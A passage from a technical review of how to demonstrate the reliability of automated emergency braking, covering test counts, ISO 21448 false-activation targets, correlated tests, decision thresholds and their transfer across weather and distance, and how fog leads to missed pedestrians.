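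IEC 61508, the general standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems, makes a similar distinction. For a function that has to act no more than once a year (low-demand mode), it limits the average probability of failure on demand. The upper limits for its four grades are 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.01 per cent, so 29, 299 and 2,995 passes correspond to the first three. For functions that act more often or work continuously, it limits the rate of dangerous failures, from one in 100,000 hours for the weakest grade to one in 100 million hours for the strictest.

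On the invented figures, a car that covers 15,000 km a year would meet a demand every 13 years, so pedestrian braking is a low-demand function. The hourly measure suits false activations better. In many chemical plants an unnecessary shutdown leaves the process in a safe state, but a car that stops on a motorway for no reason creates a hazard. At 50 km/h, one false activation per million kilometres is one per 20,000 hours, which is five times the maximum rate for the weakest grade. The comparison is loose, because IEC 61508 applies its numerical limits mainly to random hardware failures and relies on development methods to control design errors.

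The two measures can also be combined, because the number of misses per kilometre is the probability of a miss per demand multiplied by the number of demands per kilometre. According to Betschinske and colleagues, the 2022 edition of ISO 21448 permits separate estimates of the two factors. Suppose that 368 successful tests support a miss rate below 1 per cent at 97.5 per cent confidence, and that traffic data support at most one demand per 200,000 km at the same confidence. The product is then at most one miss per 20 million kilometres. The two 2.5 per cent risks of error add up to 5 per cent, which leaves 95 per cent confidence in this result. This approach saves tens of millions of kilometres of driving, provided that the 368 tests resemble the demands on the road.

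### What counts as one test

All these numbers count independent tests. If a team runs the same dummy at the same speed 299 times in one afternoon and the car passes every time, the results show that the car responds consistently to that dummy. They provide only one piece of evidence about pedestrians in general, because a detector that can handle this dummy will probably handle it every time.

Successive video frames have the same problem. The 40 or so images that the SMIRK detector receives during a four-second approach all show the same pedestrian, so a test set of 4,000 such images may contain only 100 encounters.

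*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a safety monitor that decides at each planning step whether to allow the car's next move or intervene. A made-up log in the paper shows how quickly these decisions accumulate. Six successive entries contain four correct decisions, one unnecessary intervention and one missed intervention, while the distance to the object ahead shrinks from 24.6 to 20.9 metres. At the closing speed in the log, the six decisions take about half a second. The paper's main example uses 50,000 decisions with two errors of each kind, which at the same pace would take 83 minutes of driving. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that treating successive decisions as independent is an approximation at best.

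Survey statisticians make a rough correction for such groups by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of observations in each group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. For example, if 300 runs consist of ten runs in each of 30 scenarios and the correlation is 0.5, they count as about 55 independent runs and support a limit of about 5 per cent instead of 1 per cent. If runs of the same scenario always give the same result, the 300 runs count as only 30, and the limit is 9.5 per cent. A team with no failures can't estimate ρ from its own results, because they are all the same, so it is safer to count each scenario once.

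*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) includes the dependence between tests in the calculation. Its model has two unknowns, the probability of a failure and the probability that one failure directly follows another. Small departures from independence can have a large effect on the conclusions, according to a review of such work in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025).

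Test kilometres can also repeat the same conditions. A hundred cars that commute on the same motorway for a month pass the same signs and bridges thousands of times. The fleet may record 50 false braking events that were all caused by one bridge, and a clean record on a route without such a bridge doesn't show that the function would handle one correctly. To support a failure rate for customer driving, a team has to draw its routes or staged demands from the conditions in which customers will drive, in roughly the same proportions. Even then, the function can have a low overall failure rate and still fail every time in a particular condition, a problem covered in a later section.

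In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) tested eight openly available autopilots and found that most of them could pass a hard test and then fail an easier one. Most could also complete a manoeuvre from the beginning but fail when started from a point partway through it. These autopilots steer and plan as well as brake, so the result may not carry over to a simple braking function, but it is a good reason not to save effort by counting untested easy cases as passes.

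### ISO 21448's false-alarm example

Annex B of the 2019 edition shows how a manufacturer might set a limit on false activations and convert it into a driving distance. The limit is meant to ensure that a driver with emergency braking faces no greater risk of a rear-end collision than drivers already accept without it.

The function in the example brakes when the probability that an object exists, the probability of a collision and the time to collision all cross their decision thresholds at the same time. It works between 5 and 80 km/h, brakes at up to 0.9 g and reduces speed by at most 50 km/h. A false activation counts as hazardous if it lasts longer than 340 milliseconds and an attentive driver would see no need for it.

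Many false activations are harmless because no car is close behind. To estimate how many cause a collision, the example simulates one car following another at the same speed. The simulation draws the gap and the second driver's reaction time from known distributions, makes the first car brake, and records whether the second car hits it. Repeating this many times gives P(v), the share of false activations at speed v that end in a collision.

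Accident statistics provide the rest. If N cars each travel K kilometres a year and have Aᵥ rear-end collisions a year on roads with speed limit v, the target distance between collisions is

Cᵥ = Cₐ × N × K / Aᵥ

where Cₐ is a safety factor. The distance to drive is then

Dᵥ = P(v) × Cᵥ

Annex B does not specify the numbers, so those below are invented. Ten million cars each travel 12,000 km a year, a total of 120 billion kilometres, and have 30,000 rear-end collisions a year on roads with a certain speed limit. That is one collision per 4 million kilometres, and a safety factor of 1.5 raises the target to one per 6 million. If a quarter of false activations end in a collision, the car may brake falsely four times as often, or once per 1.5 million kilometres, so the distance to drive is 1.5 million kilometres.

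This distance supports less than it appears to. A function that brakes falsely exactly once per 1.5 million kilometres on average would complete it without an event 37 per cent of the time, so a clean run gives only 63 per cent confidence. For 95 per cent, the fleet would have to drive 4.5 million kilometres. ISO suggests that the model may be cautious enough to need no further allowance for confidence, and otherwise lets the manufacturer increase the safety factor. Annex C of the same edition gives the formula for τ with the confidence level as an explicit choice. (Its text says that a clean run shows a rate "greater than or equal to" the limit, presumably a slip for "less than".)

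The benchmark is also lenient. With a safety factor of 1, a function that just met the target could cause as many rear-end collisions as human drivers do now. This would be tolerable only if the function prevented at least as many as it caused, and Betschinske and colleagues note that emergency braking usually can't prevent all the collisions that human drivers cause.

Annex B suggests dividing the driving among conditions, for example 50 per cent by day, 35 per cent at night and 15 per cent at dusk, with 5 per cent of the total in heavy rain. Of the 1.5 million kilometres in the invented example, 225,000 would be driven at dusk. If heavy rain is equally likely at all times of day, only about 11,000 would be driven at dusk in heavy rain.

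In the 2022 edition the example is in Annex C. According to Betschinske and colleagues, section C.2.2 derives an acceptable rate from accident statistics, and C.3 converts that rate into a distance to be driven. In its basic form, the newer example compares false activations directly with rear-end collisions, as if every false activation caused one. A manufacturer can relax this assumption by dividing the accepted rate of harm by three probabilities: that someone is exposed to the danger, that nobody brings it under control, and that the harm reaches a given severity. The standard prescribes no confidence level, so two manufacturers could follow the same example and drive very different distances. Going from 63 to 99 per cent confidence multiplies the distance by 4.6.

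*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) describes several faults in this division. The formula makes each probability depend only on the previous step, when it should depend on all the earlier steps. The formula also treats one kind of behaviour as the sole cause of a harm, when several may contribute and their rates should be added. Finally, it takes the three probabilities from field data, which assumes that they don't depend on the system. This last fault matters for false braking. If a function tends to brake under bridges on crowded motorways, the car behind will be closer than average, and a calculation based on average gaps will underestimate the number of collisions.

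### Rates too low to test

Halving the failure-rate limit doubles the driving distance required, and for very low limits the distance becomes impossible to cover. Butler and Finelli made this argument for aircraft control in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). To show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below one in a billion hours, a single test system would have to run for about 340,000 years without a failure.

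Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Without other evidence, a system that has run for t hours without failing has only about an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. A year without failure is therefore weak evidence that the system will run for another thousand years without one.

Kalra and Paddock applied the calculation to self-driving cars in their RAND study *Driving to Safety* (2016). The death rate on American roads was about 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. A self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate was no higher. This would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, and their software would change many times in that period.

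### Modest targets

An emergency brake that acts only on demand can have a much easier target. The driver is still responsible for the car, so a function that prevents nine in ten of the collisions the driver would otherwise cause is valuable. Only 29 independent successes are enough to support a miss rate below 10 per cent. This target is reasonable for misses, as long as drivers don't become less careful because they trust the brake.

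This answer is weaker for false activations, which add a danger the car would not otherwise have. At one per million kilometres, a million cars that each drive 15,000 km a year would produce 15,000 false activations annually. To keep that number to at most 150, a manufacturer would need a limit of one per 100 million kilometres, and a test fleet would have to drive 300 million kilometres to support it. Limiting the strength or duration of braking reduces the harm from each false activation and so permits a higher rate, but it also makes the function less effective when a pedestrian is there.

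### Backup channels

Adding a second detector that can apply the brakes by itself can also achieve a low failure rate. If each detector misses 1 per cent of demands and the misses are independent, together they miss only one demand in 10,000. Demonstrating that rate directly would take almost 30,000 tests, while a few hundred tests per detector would support the two separate rates.

The reduction in testing depends entirely on the two detectors failing independently. If 0.5 per cent of demands occur in conditions that defeat both, such as heavy spray behind a lorry, the combined miss rate is at least 0.5 per cent, fifty times the calculated figure. A radar and a camera share fewer weaknesses than two cameras do. A dark coat at dusk, for example, affects only the camera. But the radar and camera may still share training data or the software that combines their outputs. ISO's example allows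 less testing for independent elements only if the manufacturer accounts for any dependence between them. Betschinske and colleagues doubt that a fully independent second channel is usually affordable, or even desirable, for a function as complex as emergency braking.

Butler and Finelli objected that experiments can't establish independence at very low failure rates, and the problem appears even at moderate ones. A team could test the radar on the demands that the camera misses, and would need 36 successes to show, at 97.5 per cent confidence, that the radar misses at most a tenth of them. Combined with a camera that misses at most 1 per cent of demands, this supports a joint miss rate of at most 0.1 per cent. But it takes about 3,600 demands for a camera with a 1 per cent miss rate to produce 36 misses, and 2,995 successes of the combined system would support the same claim directly. Adding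 the radar may make the car much safer, but it doesn't greatly reduce the testing needed to demonstrate that.

An extra channel that can brake alone also adds its own false activations, whereas SMIRK's extra checks add misses.

### Earlier evidence and cautious beliefs

A team usually knows something about a function before testing it. Bayesian statistics expresses such knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that with few or no failures, the prior largely determines the answer. For the limit of one false activation per million kilometres, a flat prior, which treats all rates as equally likely, gives the same 3 million kilometres as before. Jeffreys' prior, a common alternative that puts more weight near zero, gives 1.9 million kilometres, even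 though nobody has learned anything more about the car. Betschinske and colleagues recommend the flat prior until there is an accepted way to include earlier knowledge.

Conservative Bayesian inference is meant to use earlier knowledge without overstating it. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence can support, then uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the worst result.

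For example, an assessor might be 90 per cent confident from earlier evidence that the miss rate is below 0.1 per cent, and have no view about the remaining 10 per cent. Before any tests, the worst case is that the function always fails in that remainder, so the chance of missing the next demand could be about 10 per cent. After 300 independent successes, the formula in Salako and Muhammad's 2025 paper gives a worst case of 0.11 per cent. The successes alone support only a limit of 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, although this is a limit on the miss rate, which is slightly different from the chance of missing the next demand.

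Most of this improvement comes from the initial belief. With 30 successes instead of 300, the worst case is still only 0.23 per cent. The belief therefore needs strong evidence. Examples in the 2025 paper include extensive successful operation elsewhere, detailed analysis of reused code, and the quality of the development process. Such evidence is harder to get for a trained detector than for ordinary software, because an assessor can learn little from the detector's code about which pedestrians it will miss. Salako and Muhammad stress that a prior that is cautious for one claim may not be for another, so the assessor has to repeat the search for each claim.

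The records also need to show whether a monitor failed by missing a danger or by intervening without need. Salako and Muhammad (2026) show that if a log records only that the monitor failed, even an assessor who tries to be cautious can reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion.

### After retraining

After a detector is retrained, the old version's 299 successes are only weak evidence about the new version. Facts about traffic remain valid, such as how often pedestrians step into the road and how closely drivers follow one another. Salako and Muhammad cite methods that carry test evidence across a change by assuming that the change is an improvement, but whether retraining has improved a detector is often in question.

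Recordings are more useful than old results. If the fleet stored the raw sensor data from its 3 million kilometres, the team can run the new version on all of it and count how often it would have braked. This works best where the old version didn't brake, because the recording then shows what happened without braking. Where the old version did brake, the braking changed what followed, and a safe outcome doesn't prove that the braking was necessary. The team then has to use a model to estimate what would have happened otherwise, and that estimate is uncertain. If the new version has different sensors, the old recordings may not match what the new sensors would have recorded.

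Recordings can also make rare events easier to estimate. Betschinske and colleagues describe a method that counts false collision predictions, which are more frequent than false braking because most don't trigger the brakes. If at most one in 50 leads to braking, a limit of one false activation per million kilometres becomes a limit of one false prediction per 20,000 km, and driving 60,000 km without a false prediction would support that limit. But showing that at most one in 50 leads to braking takes 149 false predictions without braking. At one per 20,000 km, collecting that many would take about 3 million kilometres of driving, as much as the direct test. The method saves driving only if the false predictions come from older recordings, and the team must then show that those recordings produce the same kinds of false prediction as new driving would.

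If the team did not retrain a backup channel, its own test record still applies, but it may protect the car more or less well than before. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* notes that when the learned part of a system evolves, the set of failures that the safety subsystem has to tolerate also changes. A radar that detected every pedestrian the old camera missed may not detect those the new camera misses, so the team has to test the radar and the new camera together.

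## Setting a decision threshold and checking it in other conditions

Test results apply only to the decision threshold that the function used during the tests. If developers change the threshold, they need new results, even if the trained model stays the same.

### Misses against false activations

Suppose a fleet drives 100 million kilometres and meets 200 demands, one every 500,000 km. The function responds correctly to 90 per cent of them and activates falsely once every 100,000 km. The fleet records 180 correct activations and 1,000 false ones, so only about 15 per cent of activations are justified.

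A better detection rate would hardly raise the share of activations that are justified. If the function caught all 200 demands, that share would rise to 17 per cent. For half of the activations to be justified at the original detection rate, false activations would have to fall to 180, or one per 556,000 km. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) likewise argued in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* that collisions are so rare that most alarms are false even when the system is sensitive and its false-alarm rate is low, and that drivers dislike false warnings.

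In over 3 million miles of driving by 150 trucks with collision-avoidance systems, an NHTSA field study found none of the rear-end crashes that the systems are meant to prevent, which shows how rare these events are. The systems activated often enough for the researchers to sample 6,000 activations. Many of these were advisory alerts, so not all of them were mistakes.

The next table adds two other thresholds to the example, again with assumed numbers.

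| Decision threshold | Demands caught | Misses | False activations | Justified share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 160 | 40 | 200 | 44% |
| Middle | 180 | 20 | 1,000 | 15% |
| Low | 190 | 10 | 3,000 | 6% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle avoids 20 misses but adds 800 false activations, or 40 for each miss avoided. Lowering it from middle to low adds 200 for each miss avoided. This ratio typically rises as the threshold falls because the demands that are still missed have scores close to those of ordinary background.

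Whether more correct activations justify more false ones depends on the harm involved. If a quarter of false activations end in a rear-end collision, as in the earlier invented example, the function causes 250 such collisions and acts correctly on 180 demands at the middle threshold, compared with 50 and 160 at the high threshold. Hitting a pedestrian usually does more harm than a rear-end collision, but the middle threshold would still be hard to defend, because it adds 200 collisions for 20 more correct activations.

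Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, turn this into a rule for a camera detector. The user chooses λ, the number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one miss. If a detection has probability p of being a real object, keeping it costs 1 − p false alarms on average, and dropping it costs λp. The detector should therefore keep it when 1 − p ≤ λp, which is the same as

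p ≥ 1 / (1 + λ)

With λ = 40, the threshold is a probability of about 2.4 per cent. The rule is optimal only if the probabilities are correct, and weather can make them inaccurate. With λ = 10, the threshold is 9.1 per cent, but in fog about 17 per cent of the detections near that threshold were real objects, so the detector was dropping some that it should have kept.

### What the area under the ROC curve leaves out

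Developers often summarise a detector by the area under its receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve plots the share of demands caught against the share of harmless cases in which the function acts, at each threshold. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen demand scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case. It is 0.5 for a detector that scores cases at random and 1 for one that separates the two groups perfectly.

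An acceptance limit applies to the function at one threshold, and the area under the curve doesn't show how the function performs there. In *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, Sandireddy (2026) compared two publicly available detectors on 4,306 images. Their areas were almost the same, at 0.993 and 0.995. At a threshold of 0.5, the first missed 17.3 per cent of the images with fire or smoke and the second missed 8.4 per cent. To miss no more than 5 per cent, the first needed a threshold of about 0.28 and the second about 0.42.

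Nearly all of the area under the ROC curve also comes from thresholds that no carmaker would use. At 50 km/h and ten images a second, a camera records 72 billion images over 100 million kilometres. If each image counts as one decision, 1,000 false activations over that distance amount to about one in 72 million decisions. This point is so close to the left edge of the ROC plot that the part of the curve beside it adds almost nothing to the area.

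The area under the ROC curve also stays the same when demands become rarer. In *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) give an example of a classifier that catches 60 per cent of positive cases and wrongly flags 40 per cent of negative ones. With ten cases of each kind, 60 per cent of its positive results are correct. With five positive and 15 negative cases, only 33 per cent are correct, although both of its rates on the ROC plot are unchanged.

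Finally, the area depends only on the order of the scores. If fog halved every score, the order and the area would stay the same, but a function with a fixed threshold of 0.5 would act only on cases that used to score 1.

### Learn then Test

A team that tries many thresholds on one set of recordings and keeps the best will usually overestimate that threshold's performance, because the best result is partly luck. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) describes a selection procedure that accounts for this and works with any trained model without changing it.

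Suppose the limit on the miss rate is α = 10 per cent, the accepted risk of a wrong selection is δ = 5 per cent, and the team has 100 independent demands that it did not use for training. Before looking at the results, the team writes down the candidate thresholds and the order in which it will test them. For misses, it starts with the lowest threshold, at which the function acts most readily.

For each candidate, the team supposes the opposite of what it hopes to show, namely that the miss rate is above the limit. It then calculates a p-value, which is the highest probability of seeing so few misses if that were true. With x misses in n demands,

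p = P(Bin(n, α) ≤ x)

where Bin(n, α) is the number of misses in n independent demands when the function misses each with probability α. The candidate passes if p is at most δ. The team moves to the next candidate after each pass, stops at the first failure and selects the last candidate that passed. In an invented run:

| Candidate threshold | Misses in 100 demands | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
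| 0.1 | 1 | 0.0003 | Pass |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.002 | Pass |
| 0.3 | 4 | 0.024 | Pass: selected |
| 0.4 | 7 | 0.206 | Fail: stop |

The team selects a threshold of 0.3. At 0.4, the function missed only 7 per cent of demands, but a function with a true miss rate of 10 per cent would miss 7 per cent or fewer about one time in five.

The fixed order and the stopping rule keep the total risk at or below 5 per cent, however many candidates are on the list. The team can select a threshold that exceeds the limit only if the first such candidate it tests passes, and the chance of that is at most 5 per cent. Without a fixed order, the simplest correction is to divide δ by the number of candidates. With 100 candidates, each p-value would then have to be at most 0.0005, and a candidate with as few as two misses would fail.

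Some errors are shares and not simple hits or misses, such as the share of wrong detections in an image. For these, Angelopoulos and colleagues use the Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value. If R is the average error over n images,

p = min{ exp(−n · h(min(R, α), α)), e · P(Bin(n, α) ≤ ⌈nR⌉) }

with h(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)). If there are no errors at all, this becomes (1 − α)ⁿ, the formula behind the test counts in the previous section.

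The resulting guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true error rate at the selected threshold is no higher than α. It assumes that the selection data are independent draws from one distribution, and it covers later data only if they come from the same distribution. It also limits only the average error rate. Angelopoulos and colleagues warn that all the errors may fall in one group, and they list illumination as one characteristic that might define it. Errors were uneven across groups in Sandireddy's fire alarms, although he chose their thresholds with a simpler method. The alarms missed fewer than 5 per cent of all images with fire or smoke, but over 8 per cent of those with smoke alone, which is often the first sign of a fire.

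The procedure can also handle several limits at once. Each candidate gets a p-value for every limit and is judged by the largest. If no candidate passes, the procedure returns no threshold, which is useful because a method that always returns one can hide a lack of evidence. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tested alarms that predict when a robot will fail at a task. A simpler method that always returned a threshold kept false alarms within the target in only 57 to 71 per cent of runs on familiar tasks and at most 21 per cent on new ones. Learn then Test met its targets on the new tasks in far more runs, though its guarantee doesn't formally apply there.

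### Moving a threshold to another condition

A threshold selected using recordings from clear days has no guarantee in rain. If the recordings include some rain but rain will be more common in use, the team can give the rainy recordings more weight. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) proves that such weighting can restore a limit on the average error, but large weights may require much more data. Weighting can't help with a condition missing from the recordings.

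How well a threshold works in new conditions also depends on whether they are harder or easier than those used to set it. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes experiments with language models that may decline to answer. With a threshold selected on easy examples, one model made errors in 23 per cent of its answers to hard ones, against a limit of 10 per cent. With a threshold selected on hard examples, the models stayed within the limit on easy ones because they answered none of them.

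Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, examined this question for a detector that finds cars in point clouds from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. On each of two public datasets, KITTI and nuScenes, they trained an ensemble of four PointPillars neural networks that differed only in their random initialization. The ensemble reports a car if at least three networks find it.

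Two indicators measure how uncertain a detection is. The spatial indicator rises when the networks disagree about the car's position and size. The existence indicator rises when they are less confident that anything is there. The system rejects a detection if its uncertainty is above the threshold, so a lower threshold is stricter, the opposite of a threshold on a confidence score.

Patel and Jung measured the share of wrong detections among those accepted in each frame, meaning one point cloud, and averaged it over all frames. Before computing any outcome, they fixed target limits of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 per cent for this average, and looser limits of 5 and 10 per cent for exploration. They selected a threshold with Learn then Test in one condition, applied it unchanged to separate recordings from another, and calculated a 95 per cent confidence interval for the error there. The interval leads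 to one of three outcomes, shown here with invented intervals for a limit of 10 per cent:

| Outcome | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable | The whole interval is at or below the limit | 4–8% |
| Not applicable | The whole interval is above the limit | 13–21% |
| Not determined | The interval extends from the limit or below it to above it | 7–14% |

Patel and Jung took thresholds set in one condition and applied them in another. They did this in both directions between near and far cars, between clear weather and rain, and between the KITTI and nuScenes datasets. The boundary between near and far was about 35 metres on KITTI and 21 metres on nuScenes. The weather comparison used 4,449 clear and 968 rainy daylight frames from nuScenes. Each dataset had its own ensemble, so moving a threshold between datasets also changed the detector, the sensor and the location. They treated that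 change as a control, not as a triggering condition.

No condition had enough frames to select a threshold for the 0.1 or 0.01 per cent limit. Combining the other three limits with eight transfers, two indicators and five random divisions of the data gave 240 outcomes.

#### Results when each frame counts as one unit

When every frame was counted as independent, 168 of the 240 outcomes were either "applicable" or "not applicable". At the 1 per cent limit, only the transfer of the spatial indicator from nuScenes to KITTI was "not applicable" in all five divisions. Moving from near to far cars on KITTI was "not applicable" in one division, and moving from far to near cars on nuScenes was "not applicable" in three. No change of weather was "not applicable" in any division at this limit.

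At 10 per cent, thresholds moved to far cars or into rain were not applicable in at least four of the five divisions for at least one indicator. Thresholds moved in the opposite directions were applicable every time. At 1 per cent, however, some thresholds moved from far to near cars failed, so a threshold set in a harder condition is not always safe in an easier one.

The next table shows what changed in four of the transfers that failed.

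| Transfer | Indicator | Area under the ROC curve | Wrong detections before applying the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near to far, KITTI | Spatial | 0.915 → 0.845 | 34% → 76% |
| Near to far, nuScenes | Spatial | 0.729 → 0.655 | 19% → 51% |
| Clear to rain, nuScenes | Existence | 0.844 → 0.856 | 33% → 42% |
| nuScenes to KITTI | Spatial | 0.749 → 0.905 | 35% → 55% |

The indicator separated correct from wrong detections less well for distant cars, and the area fell. In rain, the area did not fall, but with the threshold selected at the 10 per cent limit, the average error per frame rose from about 9 to 17 per cent.

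The higher base rate of wrong detections in rain explains much of this. Before the threshold was applied, 42 per cent of detections were wrong in rain, compared with 33 per cent in clear weather. In clear weather, about 12 per cent of all accepted detections were wrong. If the threshold accepts the same fractions of correct and wrong detections in rain, that figure should rise to about 17 per cent, which is what Patel and Jung measured. The average per frame rose by more because the wrong detections were also distributed differently among the frames.

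A threshold selected on nuScenes failed on KITTI for another reason, even though the area rose considerably. Uncertainty values were generally lower on KITTI, so the threshold was too lenient. At the 10 per cent limit, it accepted about 25 per cent of the wrong detections on KITTI, compared with 8 per cent on nuScenes.

Even when a moved threshold met the 1 per cent limit, it accepted at most 29 per cent of the correct detections, which Patel and Jung call retention. Thresholds selected in the same condition had a median retention of at most 33 per cent, so most of this loss comes from the strict limit and the weak indicators.

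#### Results when each sequence counts as one unit

Annotated nuScenes frames are only half a second apart, so they are not independent tests. When Patel and Jung counted each recorded sequence once, only 5 of the 240 outcomes were decided, down from 168. All five were applicable and came from nuScenes at the 10 per cent limit.

The 150 nuScenes sequences and 45 KITTI drives are too few for anything stricter. At 1 per cent, selecting a threshold takes 299 sequences, and testing it takes another 368. The results therefore don't show whether thresholds hold in rain or at a distance.

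Patel and Jung also ran a version that kept each sequence entirely in either the selection or the test data but still counted frames. Every transfer that had been not applicable in at least four divisions was again not applicable. The failures are therefore less likely to have come from having similar frames in both sets, but this version doesn't add independent sequences.

Patel and Jung point out several other limits. They tested one type of detector, one way of measuring uncertainty and one class of object, and trained the nuScenes networks for only about half of the usual schedule. Some "wrong" detections may be real cars that the annotators did not mark. The rain results come from 24 sequences, which differ from the clear ones in location and traffic as well as weather, and the label doesn't distinguish falling rain from a wet road. Rain may therefore not have caused the higher error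 in these sequences. The study also doesn't measure how often a vehicle would brake wrongly, which depends on the tracking, other sensors and motion planner that come after the detector.

### One threshold per condition or one for all

A manufacturer can respond to such failures by setting a separate threshold for each condition. Taylor and colleagues did this for a camera detector on 889 images of traffic in fog, rain, sand and snow. They used part of a method from *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) to limit the expected share of missed objects to 20 per cent. With a single threshold for all weather, the detector missed 25 per cent of objects in fog. With separate thresholds, it missed about 19 per cent in every kind of weather.

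The separate thresholds produced more false alarms in difficult conditions, with between 1.6 and 6.2 per image in the bad-weather set. On another dataset, a threshold selected on clear days missed 28 to 36 per cent of objects at night. Bringing the miss rate back to 20 per cent resulted in between 43 and 117 false alarms per image. A function that braked for each of these would be useless, though later stages can remove many of them.

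Separate thresholds also require the car to recognise the condition while driving. Distance is easy because it is part of the detection. Weather needs another signal, and the camera-based estimators that Taylor and colleagues tried could not isolate fog. If a car recognised only half of the foggy images and used the general threshold for the rest, it would miss about 22 per cent of objects in fog, which is over the limit again. The result could be worse if the car overlooks fog in the same images in which it overlooks pedestrians. Patel and Jung therefore say that the limit has to allow for errors in the rain signal.

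A common threshold avoids this problem. It must pass the selection in every condition, with δ divided by the number of conditions. A threshold that meets the limit in each condition also meets it on average, whatever the mix of weather in use. In Patel and Jung's tests with near and far cars, a common threshold was never found inapplicable, though it rejected more correct detections of near cars than a threshold selected for near cars.

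If the miss rate is limited, a common threshold has to be set for the most difficult condition, which causes more false activations in the others. Suppose the threshold needed in fog causes one false activation per 100,000 km in any weather, the clear-weather threshold causes one per million km, and 1 per cent of driving is in fog. Over 100 million km, separate thresholds would cause about 110 false activations and a common one 1,000. A manufacturer with a dependable fog signal therefore has a good reason to use it to switch thresholds. Without one, it can accept the common threshold, exclude fog from the ODD (which also requires recognising fog), or improve the detector.

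### A second limit, on missed objects

Patel and Jung's limit applies only to wrong detections, and a frame in which the system accepts nothing counts as error-free. When they applied a spatial-indicator threshold from KITTI to nuScenes, it met the 1 per cent limit because hardly any frame still contained an accepted detection.

Retention measures only part of this problem, because it counts only cars that the ensemble found. On KITTI, the ensemble found about 86 of every 100 annotated cars. If a threshold kept 29 per cent of those detections, about 25 of the 100 cars would reach the motion planner. On nuScenes, where the ensemble found only 40 of every 100, about 12 would at the same retention. These counts include distant and hidden cars that may not matter for braking, but they show that a limit on wrong detections is a poor guide to the number of missed cars.

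Patel and Jung therefore call for a second limit, on the share of all annotated cars that reach the motion planner, tested under the same conditions. Learn then Test can select a threshold for both limits together, but it may find none. In the braking example at the start of this section, no threshold in the table both catches 90 per cent of demands and keeps false activations to one per million kilometres. A team in that position needs a better detector, another sensor or a different limit.

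Some objects are missed at every threshold. In the tests by Taylor and colleagues, the detector gave no usable score to between 11 and 18 per cent of the objects, even when it kept every detection with a score of at least 0.001. That detector could not meet a 10 per cent limit on missed objects, however many false alarms the team accepted.

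## Covering the triggering conditions that are known

A team can choose a threshold for fog or test the function in fog only if fog is on its list of triggering conditions. Writing that list takes judgement, because almost anything in a street can change a camera image and most changes do no harm.

### Where the list comes from

ISO 21448 includes a list of scenario factors as a starting point. According to Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, the list is not exhaustive, and the standard has no concrete method for finding conditions it omits. If a team knows too little about how the system interacts with its surroundings, the standard recommends an exploratory method such as system-theoretic process analysis, which looks for unsafe interactions between the parts of a system. Such an analysis can suggest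 that rain matters but does not quantify its effect.

Sensor physics is a more systematic source of triggering conditions. A lidar measurement can go wrong in the air, at the surface of the object or at the receiver. Rain and snow weaken the laser beam and create false points by reflecting some of it. A dark or transparent surface returns little light. The receiver has a limited angular resolution, so a small, distant object may fall between two beams.

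*An Ontology-based Method to Identify Triggering Conditions for Perception Insufficiency* (Xing, Jia and colleagues, 2022) organises this kind of knowledge in two ontologies, or structured vocabularies of things, their properties and the relations between them. One describes what the car may meet in traffic, from other road users to particles in the air, and the other describes the stages of perception. Each pairing of a property with a stage it can disturb is a candidate triggering condition. For example, an object's low reflectivity can disturb the reflection of the laser, and the object then goes missing from the point cloud.

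The method produced 87 triggering conditions for a self-driving road sweeper. Xing and colleagues tested 20 of them in the field, and eight led to risky behaviour. That is a high proportion, but it can't be applied to the other 67, since a team may well test the most worrying conditions first.

Physics is less helpful for the trained part of the system. Xing and colleagues consider a theoretical analysis of the recognition algorithm impractical, so they instead ask which visible features of an object might disappear, such as its texture, colour or shape. This approach may miss features that a network relies on but no engineer would think to list.

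### From fog to a miss

Xing and colleagues trace each condition through a chain of events, from the surroundings to the object that the detector reports. In fog, part of the chain follows a standard formula. If V is the visibility, defined as the distance at which only 5 per cent of an object's contrast remains, the contrast at distance d is

C(d) = C₀ × e^(−3d/V)

where C₀ is the contrast in clear air. Suppose the visibility is 100 metres and a car approaches a standing pedestrian at 70 km/h in daylight.

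1. Droplets scatter the light between the pedestrian and the camera.
2. The image loses contrast. When the pedestrian is 78 metres away, or four seconds ahead, only about 10 per cent of the clear-air contrast remains.
3. The outline of the legs and shoulders disappears into the noise of the image, so the network finds few of the features it learned in training.
4. The confidence score stays below the decision threshold. If the detector needs half of the clear-air contrast, the score crosses the threshold 23 metres from the pedestrian.
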